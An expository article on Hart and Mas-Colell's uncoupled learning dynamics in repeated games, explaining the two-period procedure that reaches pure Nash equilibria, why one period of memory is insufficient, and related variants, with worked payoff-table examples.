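# Hart and Mas-Colell's uncoupled learning procedure for pure Nash equilibria, and its efficient variants

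## Repeated games, pure Nash equilibria and uncoupled play

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each player of a game, from which no player gains by changing only their own action. John Nash showed in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may randomise. His proof does not show how players would reach an equilibrium. A branch of game theory therefore studies whether players who repeatedly play the same game, each following some simple rule, settle on one.

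In many such situations the players do not know what the others want. A player's rule is *uncoupled* if it does not use the other players' payoffs. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that one such rule, the two-period procedure, reaches a *pure* Nash equilibrium (one without randomisation) with probability one in every finite game that has such an equilibrium. The procedure uses only the last two rounds of play.

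### Games, best replies and equilibria

A finite game has n players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function uᵢ for each player i. An *action profile* is one action for each player, and uᵢ assigns a number to every profile. M is the number of profiles, found by multiplying together the number of actions each player has. For example, three players with ten actions each give M = 1,000.

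In a profile a, player i plays aᵢ and the other players play a₋ᵢ. The action aᵢ is a *best reply* to a₋ᵢ if uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) for every action b available to player i. A profile is a pure Nash equilibrium if every player's action is a best reply to the other players' actions.

The running example is the following two-player game. Pradelski and Young (2010) use it in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* to test which of two equilibria a learning rule favours. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

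| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| **Row plays B** | 10, 30 | 50, 50 |

Here M = 4. A player who switched alone would fall from 40 to 10 at AA and from 50 to 30 at BB, so both are pure Nash equilibria. At AB (row plays A, column plays B), the row player would get 50 by switching to B and the column player would get 40 by switching to A, so AB is not an equilibrium. By symmetry, BA is not one either. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, and BB is better than AA for both players.

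That makes BB *efficient* and AA inefficient, since an equilibrium is efficient when no other equilibrium makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. But a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B expects 35 from A and only 30 from B, so game theorists call AA the risk-dominant equilibrium. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not favour BB over AA.

Players may also randomise. A *mixed action* is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a mixed Nash equilibrium is a profile of mixed actions in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own. In the example, if the other player chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff is 30 + 10p from A and 50 − 40p from B. These are equal at p = 0.4, so it is an equilibrium for both players to choose A with probability 0.4. Each then expects 34, less than at either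 pure equilibrium. Some games have only mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whichever faces are showing, the loser would gain by switching.

### Playing the game again and again

The players play the game repeatedly, in periods t = 1, 2, 3, .... In each period they choose their actions at the same time, possibly at random, and then everyone sees the whole action profile. A rule for player i specifies a mixed action after every possible history.

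A rule has *R-recall* if it depends only on the action profiles of the last R periods. Players observe the actions taken but not the probabilities with which they were chosen. A rule is *stationary* if it does not depend on the date, so the same recent history always leads to the same mixed action. A rule is *uncoupled* if player i's strategy in each game (u₁, …, uₙ) depends on the game only through uᵢ, so player i behaves identically after the same history in any two games that differ only in the other players' payoffs.

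Stationarity matters because, as Hart and Mas-Colell point out, players whose rules could depend on the date might use their actions in the first T periods to signal their payoff functions to one another. Uncoupledness would then exclude very little.

Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, compares uncoupled rules with a stricter class, *completely uncoupled* rules. Under these, a player uses only their own past actions and the payoffs they received, without seeing anyone else's actions or even knowing how many other players there are.

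The most obvious uncoupled rule is for each player to choose a best reply to the other's previous action. This rule is stationary and has 1-recall, but it can fail to reach a pure Nash equilibrium in the running example. From AB, the row player answers B with B and the column player answers A with A, so play moves to BA. The same reasoning then returns play to AB, and the players alternate forever between two profiles that neither of them wants.

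Random moves can break such cycles. They can be analysed using a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. When all players use stationary R-recall rules, the state consists of the last R profiles, so there are Mᴿ states. The example has 4 states with one period of recall and 16 with two. A state is *absorbing* if the process never leaves it. Suppose that from every state some path of positive probability leads to an absorbing state. Because there are finitely many states, there is a number of steps k and a probability p > 0 such that, from any state, the process is absorbed within k steps with probability at least p. The probability that it has not been absorbed after mk steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows.

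### Why no player can recognise an equilibrium alone

When players can move at random, a natural plan is to try profiles at random and stop at the first equilibrium. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on every player's payoff function, and each player knows only their own.

Suppose that play in the running example has reached BB, where the row player can check that B is a best reply to B. If the column player's payoff at BA rises from 30 to 60 and nothing else changes, the column player prefers A whatever the row player does, so BB is no longer an equilibrium and only AA remains. The row player's payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule the row player must follow the same instructions at BB in both, although the search is over only in the first.

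Staying at an equilibrium takes much less information than finding one. At BB in the original game, each player needs only their own payoffs and the other's action to see that they should not move. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) stress this difference in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, and their main theorem shows how much it can matter.

### The 2003 impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns deterministic, stationary rules in continuous time. Each player's mixed action xᵢ changes at a rate Fᵢ(x; uᵢ), which depends on all players' current mixed actions and on player i's own payoff function. Players see one another's exact probabilities, which is more than they see in the discrete setting above.

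Hart and Mas-Colell consider games with a single Nash equilibrium, where convergence should be easiest. If rules could depend on everyone's payoffs, one could compute the equilibrium x* and move x straight towards it, at rate x* − x. They show that uncoupled rules cannot guarantee convergence. For some games, no smooth uncoupled rule of this type leads to the equilibrium in every nearby game, however small the neighbourhood. Convergence here includes a standard stability condition, that small displacements from the equilibrium die out at an exponential rate. The result does not require players to be rational or to move towards higher payoffs.

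One of the two proofs uses three players in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to differ from the next player. Player i receives aᵢ for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the opposite combination, and 0 when the two match. The numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all close to 1. Player i chooses the first action with probability xᵢ. The game has no pure equilibrium, so the players must randomise, and player 3 is willing to do so only if both actions have the same expected payoff. This happens when a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, or x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃).

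So player 1's equilibrium behaviour depends on a₃, a number in player 3's payoff function that player 1 does not know. If all three parameters equal 1, everyone plays ½. If a₃ rises to 1.1, player 1 should play about 0.524 while the other two stay at ½, even though player 1's own payoffs have not changed.

Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) explain the argument in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*. As a₃ varies slightly around 1, player 1's equilibrium probability passes through every value near ½. Each of these positions is the equilibrium of some game in the family, so play must be able to rest there. Player 1 has the same payoff function in all these games and so uses the same F₁. Hence F₁ is zero whenever players 2 and 3 are at ½ and player 1 is near ½. This means that player 1 does not react to their own displacement, and by symmetry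 the same is true of players 2 and 3.

Near an equilibrium, the behaviour of the system depends on its Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each Fᵢ changes with each xⱼ. The argument above shows that the diagonal entries are zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, as exponential stability requires. Hart and Mas-Colell also vary a₂ and a₃ together and find that each player can react only to the next player in the circle. The rows of the matrix are then (0, c, 0), (0, 0, d) and (e, 0, 0), and every eigenvalue λ satisfies λ³ = cde. If cde is not zero, at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part, and some small displacements grow. If cde is zero, all the eigenvalues are zero, and the system lacks the exponential stability that the theorem requires.

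The other proof uses a game in which two players each choose a point in a disk. Near the centre, each player's best reply is twice the other's position. The only equilibrium is pure, with both players at the centre. Uncoupled rules fail in this game too, so their failure does not depend on circles or mixed actions.

Game theorists had known since the 1960s that particular rules, most of them versions of moving towards better payoffs, could fail to reach equilibrium. The 2003 theorem attributes this failure to players' missing information about each other's payoffs. Consistent with this, uncoupled rules do converge in some special classes of games, such as two-player games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, so that a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's. The theorem leaves open what players can achieve if they move at random and remember past play,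 which the 2006 paper examines.

### Regret matching, an earlier procedure by the same authors

Hart and Mas-Colell also introduced a better-known uncoupled rule, *regret matching*, which is easy to confuse with the two-period procedure. It comes from *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), and some later writers call it simply their adaptive procedure. It is designed to lead to correlated equilibrium rather than pure Nash equilibrium.

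In Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, a referee draws an action profile from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing any recommended action with another. Nash equilibria are the special case in which the recommendations are independent. Hart and Mas-Colell (2012), in *Simple Adaptive Strategies*, illustrate the idea with the weather. In the running example, the players could choose BB on sunny days, which are 60% of the total, and AA on the rest. Neither would gain by deviating, and each would average 46. If they instead chose B independently 60% of the time, they would fail to match on 48% of days.

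Under regret matching, a player who last chose action j calculates, for each other action k, how much more they would have earned by playing k every time they played j. The regret for k is this amount divided by the number of periods played so far, or zero if k would have done no better. The player switches to k with probability equal to its regret divided by a large constant μ, and otherwise repeats j.

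Suppose that after ten periods the row player of the example has chosen A four times, including the last period, and that in those four periods the column player chose A once and B three times. The row player earned 40 + 3 × 30 = 130 in those periods and would have earned 10 + 3 × 50 = 160 by playing B instead. The regret is (160 − 130)/10 = 3. For these payoffs μ must exceed 100. With μ = 120, the row player switches to B with probability 3/120 = 0.025.

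If everyone plays this way, the long-run frequencies of the action profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The frequencies approach this set exactly when all regrets vanish, because a player's average gain from replacing j by k in the past is the sum used to test for a correlated equilibrium, with observed frequencies in place of the referee's probabilities. The players need no referee because the history they all observe correlates their choices.

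Regret matching brings the frequencies of play close to a set, but they may drift near it while the actions keep changing. Under the 2006 two-period procedure, the actions themselves converge to a single pure Nash equilibrium, which the players then repeat for ever. Regret matching also adjusts play gradually, using running averages over the whole past, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell describe the two-period procedure as a form of exhaustive search.

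Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, studied the common variant of regret matching that computes the regret for each action over all past periods, whatever the player did in them. A descendant of this variant was a central component of the programs that mastered poker. The researchers constructed games in which two players with m actions each always receive identical payoffs, and proved that regret matching can still need a number of rounds exponential in m to come near a Nash equilibrium. The delay occurs because the action that would improve the payoffs has built up a large negative regret, and the players do not try it until that regret rises above zero. In the same games, however, the frequencies of play come within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium,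 in a number of rounds that grows only as 1/ε².

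## The two-period procedure and the proof that it converges

Under the two-period procedure, players choose actions at random until the same profile occurs twice in a row. Each player then privately checks whether their own action is a best reply, and repeats it if it is or draws again at random if it isn't. If every player's action is a best reply, the profile is a pure Nash equilibrium and play stays there.

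### The rule

Let a′ be the profile of two periods ago and a the profile of the last period. Hart and Mas-Colell define the rule for player i as follows:

- If a′ = a and aᵢ is a best reply to a₋ᵢ, play aᵢ again.
- In every other case, draw an action uniformly at random from all of player i's actions.

The condition a′ = a applies to the whole profile, so a player who repeated an action while somebody else changed theirs must draw again, even if the repeated action is a best reply. The draw may produce the same action again.

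In the first two periods there is no pair of past profiles to compare, so in Talebi's version the players begin with two random draws:

```
Rule for player i

in periods 1 and 2:
    draw an action uniformly at random

in every later period t:
    x = profile played in period t-2
    y = profile played in period t-1
    if x = y and player i's action in y is a best reply
       to the other players' actions in y:
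        play the same action as in y
    else:
        draw an action uniformly at random
```

The rule is uncoupled because it uses only player i's own payoffs. It has 2-recall and is stationary except at the start.

### The theorem

Theorem 3 of the 2006 paper states that there are uncoupled, stationary, 2-recall rules that guarantee *almost sure convergence of play* to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. Hart and Mas-Colell prove it by showing that the rule above guarantees such convergence.

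Almost sure convergence of play means that, with probability one, the players reach a period after which they play the same pure Nash equilibrium for ever. The period and the equilibrium may differ between runs. Runs that never settle are possible, but together they have probability zero. In the running example, the players could alternate between AB and BA for ever, but each further step has probability 1/4, so the pattern lasts k more steps with probability (1/4)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

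This kind of convergence is demanding, since many learning rules guarantee only that play is near an equilibrium in most periods, or that long-run frequencies approach some set. But Schipper (2015) notes in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* that the definition is weak in another respect, because it requires nothing in games whose only equilibria are mixed. It also sets no limit on the time the players need, which grows with the number of profiles.

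### The proof

The state of the process is the pair (a′, a), so there are M² states. Hart and Mas-Colell divide them into four regions, according to whether the last two profiles were the same and whether the latest one is a pure Nash equilibrium.

| Region | Last two profiles | Latest profile | Number of states in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | the same | equilibrium | 2 |
| S₂ | different | equilibrium | 6 |
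| S₃ | different | not an equilibrium | 6 |
| S₄ | the same | not an equilibrium | 2 |

Suppose that the game has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, and call it ā.

**Repeated equilibria (S₁) are absorbing.** In a state (a, a) where a is an equilibrium, every player sees a repetition and is already playing a best reply. Each player therefore repeats their action, so the state remains (a, a) in every later period.

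**From S₂, play can reach S₁ in one step.** The last two profiles differ, so every player draws an action independently and uniformly at random, and each of the M profiles comes up with probability 1/M. The players therefore repeat the equilibrium a with probability 1/M, which makes the new state (a, a).

**From S₃, play can reach S₂ in one step.** Every player again draws at random, and with probability 1/M the result is ā, which makes the new state (a, ā). Its two profiles differ because ā is an equilibrium and a is not.

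**From S₄, play can reach S₂ or S₃ in one step.** Since the repeated profile a is not an equilibrium, at least one player is not best-replying and so draws an action at random. That player has at least two actions, so with probability at least 1/2 they choose a different one, and the new profile differs from a whatever the other players do.

The longest of these routes, from S₄ through S₃ and S₂ to S₁, takes three steps and has probability at least 1/2 × 1/M × 1/M = 1/(2M²). Routes from the other regions are shorter and at least as likely. So from any state, the players lock into an equilibrium within three steps with probability at least 1/(2M²), which is 1/32 in the running example. The probability that they are still searching after 3m steps is therefore at most (1 − 1/(2M²))ᵐ. This tends to zero as m grows, which proves the theorem.

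The argument holds however play began. Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014), in *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, connect this with self-stabilization, a property that computer scientists want in distributed systems. A *self-stabilizing* system reaches a stable state from every initial state, so it recovers from a fault that scrambles its memory. The two-period procedure also recovers if the payoffs change once and then stay fixed, because the players keep checking the repeated profile against their current payoffs. If the profile is no longer an equilibrium, at least one player will start to draw again.

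### A run that stops and a run that does not

Here is one possible run in the running example, where AA pays each player 40 and BB pays each player 50.

| Period | Profile | Region after this period | What the players do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | – | both draw |
| 2 | AB | S₄ | neither is best-replying, so both draw |
| 3 | BA | S₃ | both draw |
| 4 | BB | S₂ | both draw |
| 5 | AB | S₃ | both draw |
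| 6 | AA | S₂ | both draw |
| 7 | AA | S₁ | both are best-replying, so both repeat |
| 8 | AA | S₁ | both repeat, and so on for ever |

In period 4 the players reach the better equilibrium, BB, and in period 5 they leave it. The rule makes this likely because both players draw again after a first visit to an equilibrium, and here they have only a one-in-four chance of repeating it. Two periods later they reach AA, happen to repeat it, and stay there with 40 each. The rule checks only whether a player could gain by moving alone, so AA passes just as BB would.

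In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 from the column player if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The game has no pure equilibrium, so S₁ and S₂ are empty and play moves between the other two regions forever.

Suppose both players have shown heads twice in a row. The row player is winning and shows heads again. The column player chooses at random. Half the time the choice is heads, and the situation repeats. Otherwise it is tails, so the last two profiles differ and both players choose at random in the next period. A profile that differs from the one before it is therefore repeated with probability 1/4, and a profile that has come up twice in a row is repeated with probability 1/2. It follows that, in the long run, one period in three repeats the previous period's profile.

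By symmetry, each of the four combinations of faces comes up a quarter of the time. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies has the same frequencies, but only because of the game's particular payoffs. Babichenko (2010), in *Uncoupled automata and pure Nash equilibria*, defines a *best-reply game* for every game, in which a player receives 1 for a best reply and 0 for anything else. The two games have the same pure equilibria, and the two-period procedure runs identically in both, because the players use their payoffs only to check for best replies. If the row player receives 10 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, no best reply changes, so each player still shows heads half the time under the procedure. In the mixed equilibrium, however, the column player now shows heads with probability only 2/13.

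### What each part of the rule does

Hart and Mas-Colell describe the strategies as a combination of search and testing. The search is ordinary random search. Each player tests individually, but they all test at the same time, when they see a repetition.

The search has to be undirected. It might seem wasteful for players to draw from all their actions when they know which ones would have paid more, but a player who tries only improvements can miss an equilibrium for ever. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give this example:

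| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is Top-Left, which is by far the best outcome for both players. Suppose play starts at Middle-Centre and players move only when doing so raises their payoff against the other's current action. The column player moves to Right, the row player answers with Bottom, the column player returns to Centre, and the row player returns to Middle. They cycle through these four cells forever, because a player who moved alone to Top or Left would get 0. Under the two-period procedure, every profile that differs from the one before it is followed by Top-Left with probability 1/9.

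Hart and Mas-Colell note that requiring players never to choose their currently worst action, a very mild standard of sensible behaviour, would rule out general convergence to Nash equilibria. When each player has two actions, this requirement forces everyone to best-reply, which produces the endless alternation between AB and BA in the running example.

A more recent theorem suggests why bad moves help. In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) study sequences of play in which players who are best-replying keep their strategies, while the others, who are dissatisfied, may switch to any strategy. They prove that in every finite game, with mixed strategies allowed, some such sequence leads from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium. At each step of the path they construct, the dissatisfied players switch to strategies that leave them dissatisfied and make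 at least one more player dissatisfied. When no more players can be made dissatisfied, one further move reaches equilibrium. The proof shows that a path exists, but not how players would find it. The two-period procedure does something similar in a much cruder way. As soon as one dissatisfied player breaks a repetition, all the players draw at random, including the satisfied ones.

Two procedures that Dean Foster and Peyton Young designed for mixed equilibria also search at random after a failed test. In *regret testing*, for example, a player plays one mixed action for many periods, then picks a new one at random if some other action would have done better by more than a set tolerance. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, calls the random search a crucial feature of both procedures.

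The players test a profile when it repeats. They all see the same history, so they know when to test without messages or a clock. Talebi describes a rule that looks simpler but does need them. In odd periods the players draw actions at random. In even periods they vote on the result, with action 1 meaning "I was best-replying" and action 2 meaning "I was not". If everybody votes 1, they return to the actions of the last odd period and keep them forever. This rule also finds a pure equilibrium with probability one, but the players have to know whether the date is odd or even, agree on a code, and remember that the vote succeeded. In the two-period procedure, the players' ordinary actions serve as votes, because a player who is best-replying keeps the same action and one who is not eventually changes it.

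Repetition can do this job without any randomness. Jaggard and colleagues construct a deterministic rule with three periods of recall that reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The players agree in advance on a fixed circular order of the profiles, and then follow three instructions:

- If the last two profiles are the same, each player plays a best reply to that profile, and stays put if their current action is one.
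- If a profile came up twice and then a different one followed, the players conclude that the repeated profile failed, and play its successor in the order.
- Otherwise they repeat the latest profile, which puts it up for testing.

In the running example, let the order be AA, AB, BA, BB. If AB has just come up twice, play continues BA, BA, AB, BB, BB and then stays at BB. The agreed order replaces the random draws, and the third period of memory lets the players track their position in it.

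No player can recognize an equilibrium alone, but each can check privately whether their own action is a best reply. Nobody has to collect the results, because one failed check is enough to disturb the repetition. This may take time, since a player who fails the check draws from all their actions and may draw the same one again.

The lock-in follows from the other parts. When all players pass, they all repeat their actions, which recreates the state in which they passed. Hart and Mas-Colell call this pattern self-replicating.

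The players stop searching without ever learning that the search is over. Suppose that BB has just come up twice in the altered example, where the column player would get 60 at BA. The column player fails the test in every period, but draws at random from two actions and so plays B again half the time. If BB comes up once more, the row player cannot tell whether it is a real equilibrium. Ten more repetitions would happen by luck only about one time in a thousand, so the row player could become fairly confident that it is. The procedure does not require the row player to decide, because they do the same thing either way.

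### Ties and unequal odds

Rules in which a best-replying player always repeats their action can fail to reach an equilibrium when payoffs tie. If a player's action is one of several best replies, the player keeps it, even though the only equilibrium may require one of the others. This is part of the reason one period of memory is not enough.

In the two-period procedure, a player who is best replying is sure to repeat the same action only while the whole profile repeats. Once any player changes action, every player draws from all of their actions, so ties between best replies cannot leave anyone stuck. The proof does not assume that best replies are unique.

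Ties cause no problem at an equilibrium either, because the test is whether the current action is *a* best reply. Suppose the column player in the running example gets 50 at BA as well as at BB. At BB they are then indifferent between A and B, but under the rule they keep B, so BB remains absorbing. If indifferent players instead chose at random among their best replies, the column player would eventually switch to A, and the players would leave the equilibrium.

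The distribution also need not be uniform. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that any distribution works if it gives every action a positive probability. Different players may use different distributions. The proof needs only that every profile has a positive probability when all the players draw. If q is the smallest of these probabilities, q replaces 1/M for hitting or repeating an equilibrium, and some other positive number replaces 1/2 for breaking a repetition.

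Unequal probabilities can affect where the search ends. If both players in the running example draw B with probability 0.9, a joint draw gives BB 81% of the time and AA only 1% of the time. Convergence is still certain, but play is much more likely to end at BB. Giving an action probability zero could remove the guarantee of convergence, because the game's only equilibrium might require that action.

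### What the guarantee assumes

Every player must see what all the others did. Otherwise, players could not tell whether a profile had repeated or which actions they were replying to.

Each player must also know their own payoff function, including the payoffs from actions they have not tried. At AA, the row player has to know that B would have given them a payoff of 10. Players who observed only the payoffs they received would have to try other actions to learn what those actions yield, even at a profile that looked like an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore expect stationary rules for such players to achieve at best a weaker kind of convergence, such as equilibrium play in most periods.

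Finally, the theorem assumes that everyone follows the rule, but it doesn't show that they have a reason to. Schipper shows that this assumption is substantial, because a player whose opponent learns in an uncoupled way can sometimes gain by departing from their own rule.

Players can manage with much less memory than it takes to store the last two profiles. Storing them requires a player to distinguish M² situations, which is a million for three players with ten actions each. Babichenko measures memory by the number of states in an *automaton*, a device that moves between a finite number of internal states and plays an action that depends on the current one. He shows that with three or more players, a player with m actions needs only 2m states if the moves between states can be random. In the example, that is 20 states. No uncoupled rule can guarantee convergence if every player has fewer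 than 2m states.

In his construction each action has two versions, and the players stand in a circle. One version fits if the next player in the circle is playing their first action, and the other fits if that player is playing anything else. Players keep their state if their action is a best reply and their version fits, and otherwise they draw a new state at random. Every equilibrium has a set of versions that fit, so the players can settle there. Away from equilibrium, one player's change of action can spoil the fit of the player before them, and the misfit can spread around the circle until everyone is drawing at random. In the two-period procedure, a broken repetition makes everyone draw at random in a single step.

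Hart and Mas-Colell credit Aniol Llorente with showing that one player needs to remember only the last profile, provided that all the others remember the last two. If a second player is also limited to one period, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

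## Why one period of memory is not enough

A player with 1-recall sees only the last profile, so they cannot tell whether it is new or has been repeating for a hundred periods. Hart and Mas-Colell prove in Theorem 1 of their 2006 paper that no uncoupled, stationary, 1-recall rule guarantees almost sure convergence of play to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. This holds however the players randomize, so randomness alone does not overcome the 2003 impossibility result.

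### The switching argument

The proof begins with this two-player game:

| | Column plays α | Column plays β | Column plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays α** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Row plays β** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Row plays γ** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without γ, the game is matching pennies, with the row player trying to match. A player gets 1 whenever the opponent plays γ, and gets 0 for playing γ against α or β. The only pure equilibrium is therefore (γ, γ).

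Suppose some uncoupled, stationary, 1-recall rule guaranteed convergence, and the last profile was (α, γ). The row player gets 1 and is best-replying. The column player gets 0 and would rather play β.

Now suppose the column player's payoff is raised to 2 at (α, γ) and at (γ, α), and all other payoffs stay the same. The column player's best reply to α is then γ, so (α, γ) is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because at (γ, γ) the column player would now switch to α. The rule must therefore bring play to (α, γ) in this game and keep it there. The row player remembers only the last profile, so if they had a positive probability of switching away from α at (α, γ), they would have the same probability every time play was there. Play would then be certain to leave (α, γ) eventually. So the row player must repeat α with certainty.

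But the row player has the same payoff function in both games. Under an uncoupled rule, they must therefore also repeat α at (α, γ) in the original game, where (α, γ) is not an equilibrium.

The argument works at every profile where the row player is best-replying, because raising the column player's payoff to 2 at that profile and at (γ, α) makes the profile the only pure equilibrium. By symmetry, it also works for the column player. So in this game, any 1-recall rule that guarantees convergence in general must make a best-replying player repeat their action.

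With that restriction the players can never reach (γ, γ) from any other profile. If neither is playing γ, one of them is winning at matching pennies and stays put, so at most one can move to γ. If exactly one is playing γ, the other gets 1 from every action, so is already best-replying and stays put. If the first profile is drawn uniformly at random, the players have a one-in-nine chance of ever playing the equilibrium, because they must start there.

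A second period of memory removes most of the restriction. When a profile might be the only equilibrium, a best-replying player must still stay there once it has occurred twice in a row, because if it is the only equilibrium, play has to remain in that state forever. After the first occurrence, though, the player is free to move. Under the two-period procedure, all players then choose actions at random, and in this game they reach (γ, γ) with probability 1/9.

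### Three players without ties

The two-player game depends on ties. A player facing γ is indifferent between all three actions, and so has no reason to move to γ. Hart and Mas-Colell's other example has three players and is generic in the sense that every best reply is unique.

The players form a circle, in which player 1 follows player 3, player 2 follows player 1, and player 3 follows player 2. Each chooses α, β or γ. The payoffs from each choice depend on how many of the other two play γ:

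| The other two players | Payoff from differing | Payoff from matching | Payoff from γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plays γ | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| One plays γ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Both play γ | 0 | 0 | 6 |

"Differing" means playing α against β or β against α. In the first line, a player is compared with the player they follow, and in the second, with the only other player not playing γ. In the last line there is nobody to compare with, so both α and β give a payoff of 0. The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ, γ), where everyone gets 6.

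The switching argument is simpler here. When a player is best-replying, we can replace every other player's payoff function with one that makes their current action strictly dominant. The first player's best reply to those actions is unique, so the current profile becomes the only equilibrium. With one period of memory, that player must stay there.

If play starts at (α, β, α), players 2 and 3 differ from the players they follow and get 4 each, so they stay. Player 1 matches player 3, gets 0, and is the only one who can move. If player 1 moves to β, play reaches (β, β, α), where player 2 is now the one who matches. If player 1 moves to γ, play reaches (γ, β, α), where players 2 and 3 get 3 each and are still best-replying, so again only player 1 can move.

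At every profile the players can reach, exactly one player is dissatisfied, and of the other two, one plays α and the other plays β. So at most one player ever plays γ, and the players never reach the equilibrium, where all three play γ.

Play does not settle into the frequencies of a mixed equilibrium either. The game has two mixed equilibria. In one, each player chooses α and β with probability 1/2 each. In the other, each player chooses α and β with probability 1/4 each and γ with probability 1/2. The profiles (α, α, α) and (β, β, β) would together occur 1/4 of the time in the first equilibrium and 1/32 of the time in the second, but from (α, β, α) the players never reach either profile.

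### Where one period is enough

In generic games with only two players, one period of memory suffices. Proposition 2 of the 2006 paper gives the following rule:

- If your last action was a best reply to the other player's last action, repeat it.
- Otherwise, draw an action uniformly at random from all your actions.

Every pure equilibrium is absorbing under this rule, because both players repeat their actions there. We must still show that play can reach one. Let (ā₁, ā₂) be an equilibrium, and suppose the players are at a profile (a₁, a₂) that is not an equilibrium. At least one player, say the column player, is not best-replying. With probability at least 1/M, the column player draws ā₂ while the row player repeats a₁, which brings them to (a₁, ā₂). If a₁ = ā₁, this profile is the equilibrium.

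If it is not, the row player is playing something other than ā₁, which is the only best reply to ā₂ because best replies are unique. The row player is therefore dissatisfied and draws at random. With probability at least 1/M they draw ā₁ while the column player plays ā₂ again. From any profile, then, the players reach an equilibrium within two periods with probability at least 1/M², so they eventually reach one with probability one.

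In the 3×3 game above, this second step fails. When the column player reaches γ while the row player is at α, the row player stays because α is as good a reply as γ. The column player is dissatisfied and soon leaves γ again. With three players, the step can fail even without ties, because one player's arrival at an equilibrium action does not always make another player dissatisfied. At (γ, β, α), for example, player 1 has reached γ, but players 2 and 3 are content with their current actions.

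Jaggard and colleagues worked out exactly which sizes of game one period of memory can handle. They only needed to consider Proposition 2's rule, because no other 1-recall rule can do better. By the switching argument, best-replying players must stay. A dissatisfied player must have some chance of moving, since the others might all be best-replying and so unable to move. Proposition 2's rule lets a dissatisfied player make any possible move, so if it cannot reach an equilibrium from some profile, neither can a rule that allows fewer moves.

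| | One period suffices | One period does not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| **All games** | two players, at least one with only two actions | every other size |
| **Games with unique best replies** | two players; three players, at least one with only two actions | every other size |

The running example, with two actions for each player, is one of the easy cases. At AB both players are dissatisfied and draw an action at random, so they reach AA or BB in the next period with probability 1/2. Unlike players who always best-reply, they don't alternate between AB and BA forever.

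The rule can fail even in very small games. One of Jaggard and colleagues' examples has three players with two actions each and a single tie. When player 3 chooses their second action, players 1 and 2 play matching pennies. When player 3 chooses their first action, players 1 and 2 both prefer their own first actions. Player 3 always gets 1 from the second action, and gets 1 from the first only if both of the others choose their first actions too. The only pure equilibrium is for everyone to choose the first action. But if player 3 starts with the second action, they are always best-replying and never move, so players 1 and 2 keep playing matching pennies and never settle.

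With four players, the tie is unnecessary. Players 3 and 4 want only to match each other, so if both start at their first action, they stay there. While they do, players 1 and 2 play matching pennies. Players 1 and 2 would both want to match if players 3 and 4 both switched to their second action, but neither player 3 nor player 4 has a reason to switch.

All these results allow random moves. For deterministic players, one period of memory is never enough, whatever the size of the game. Two periods are enough if every player has at least four actions. Jaggard and colleagues number each player's actions in a circle and have the players work through the profiles in an agreed order, in which no player's number rises by more than one at a time. A player who is not best-replying signals this by moving back one place. With at least four actions, a step back cannot be confused with the search's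 forward steps, so players can tell from the last two profiles whether they are testing a profile or rejecting one. Jaggard and colleagues conjecture that deterministic players need a third period in some smaller games.

### How little extra memory is needed

The 3×3 game illustrates Llorente's refinement that one player can manage with 1-recall if all the others have 2-recall. Suppose the row player follows Proposition 2's rule, the column player follows the two-period procedure, and they have just played (α, α) twice. The column player gets 0 and draws at random. If the draw is β, the profile becomes (α, β), and the row player gets 0 and draws next. The column player is now best-replying and would have to stay with only one period of memory. But because the profile has just changed, the column player draws too, and the two reach (γ, γ) with probability 1/9. The row player then stays, and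 with probability 1/3 the column player draws γ again, after which both stay at the equilibrium. If both players had 1-recall, they would never reach (γ, γ) from (α, α), as Theorem 1's argument shows.

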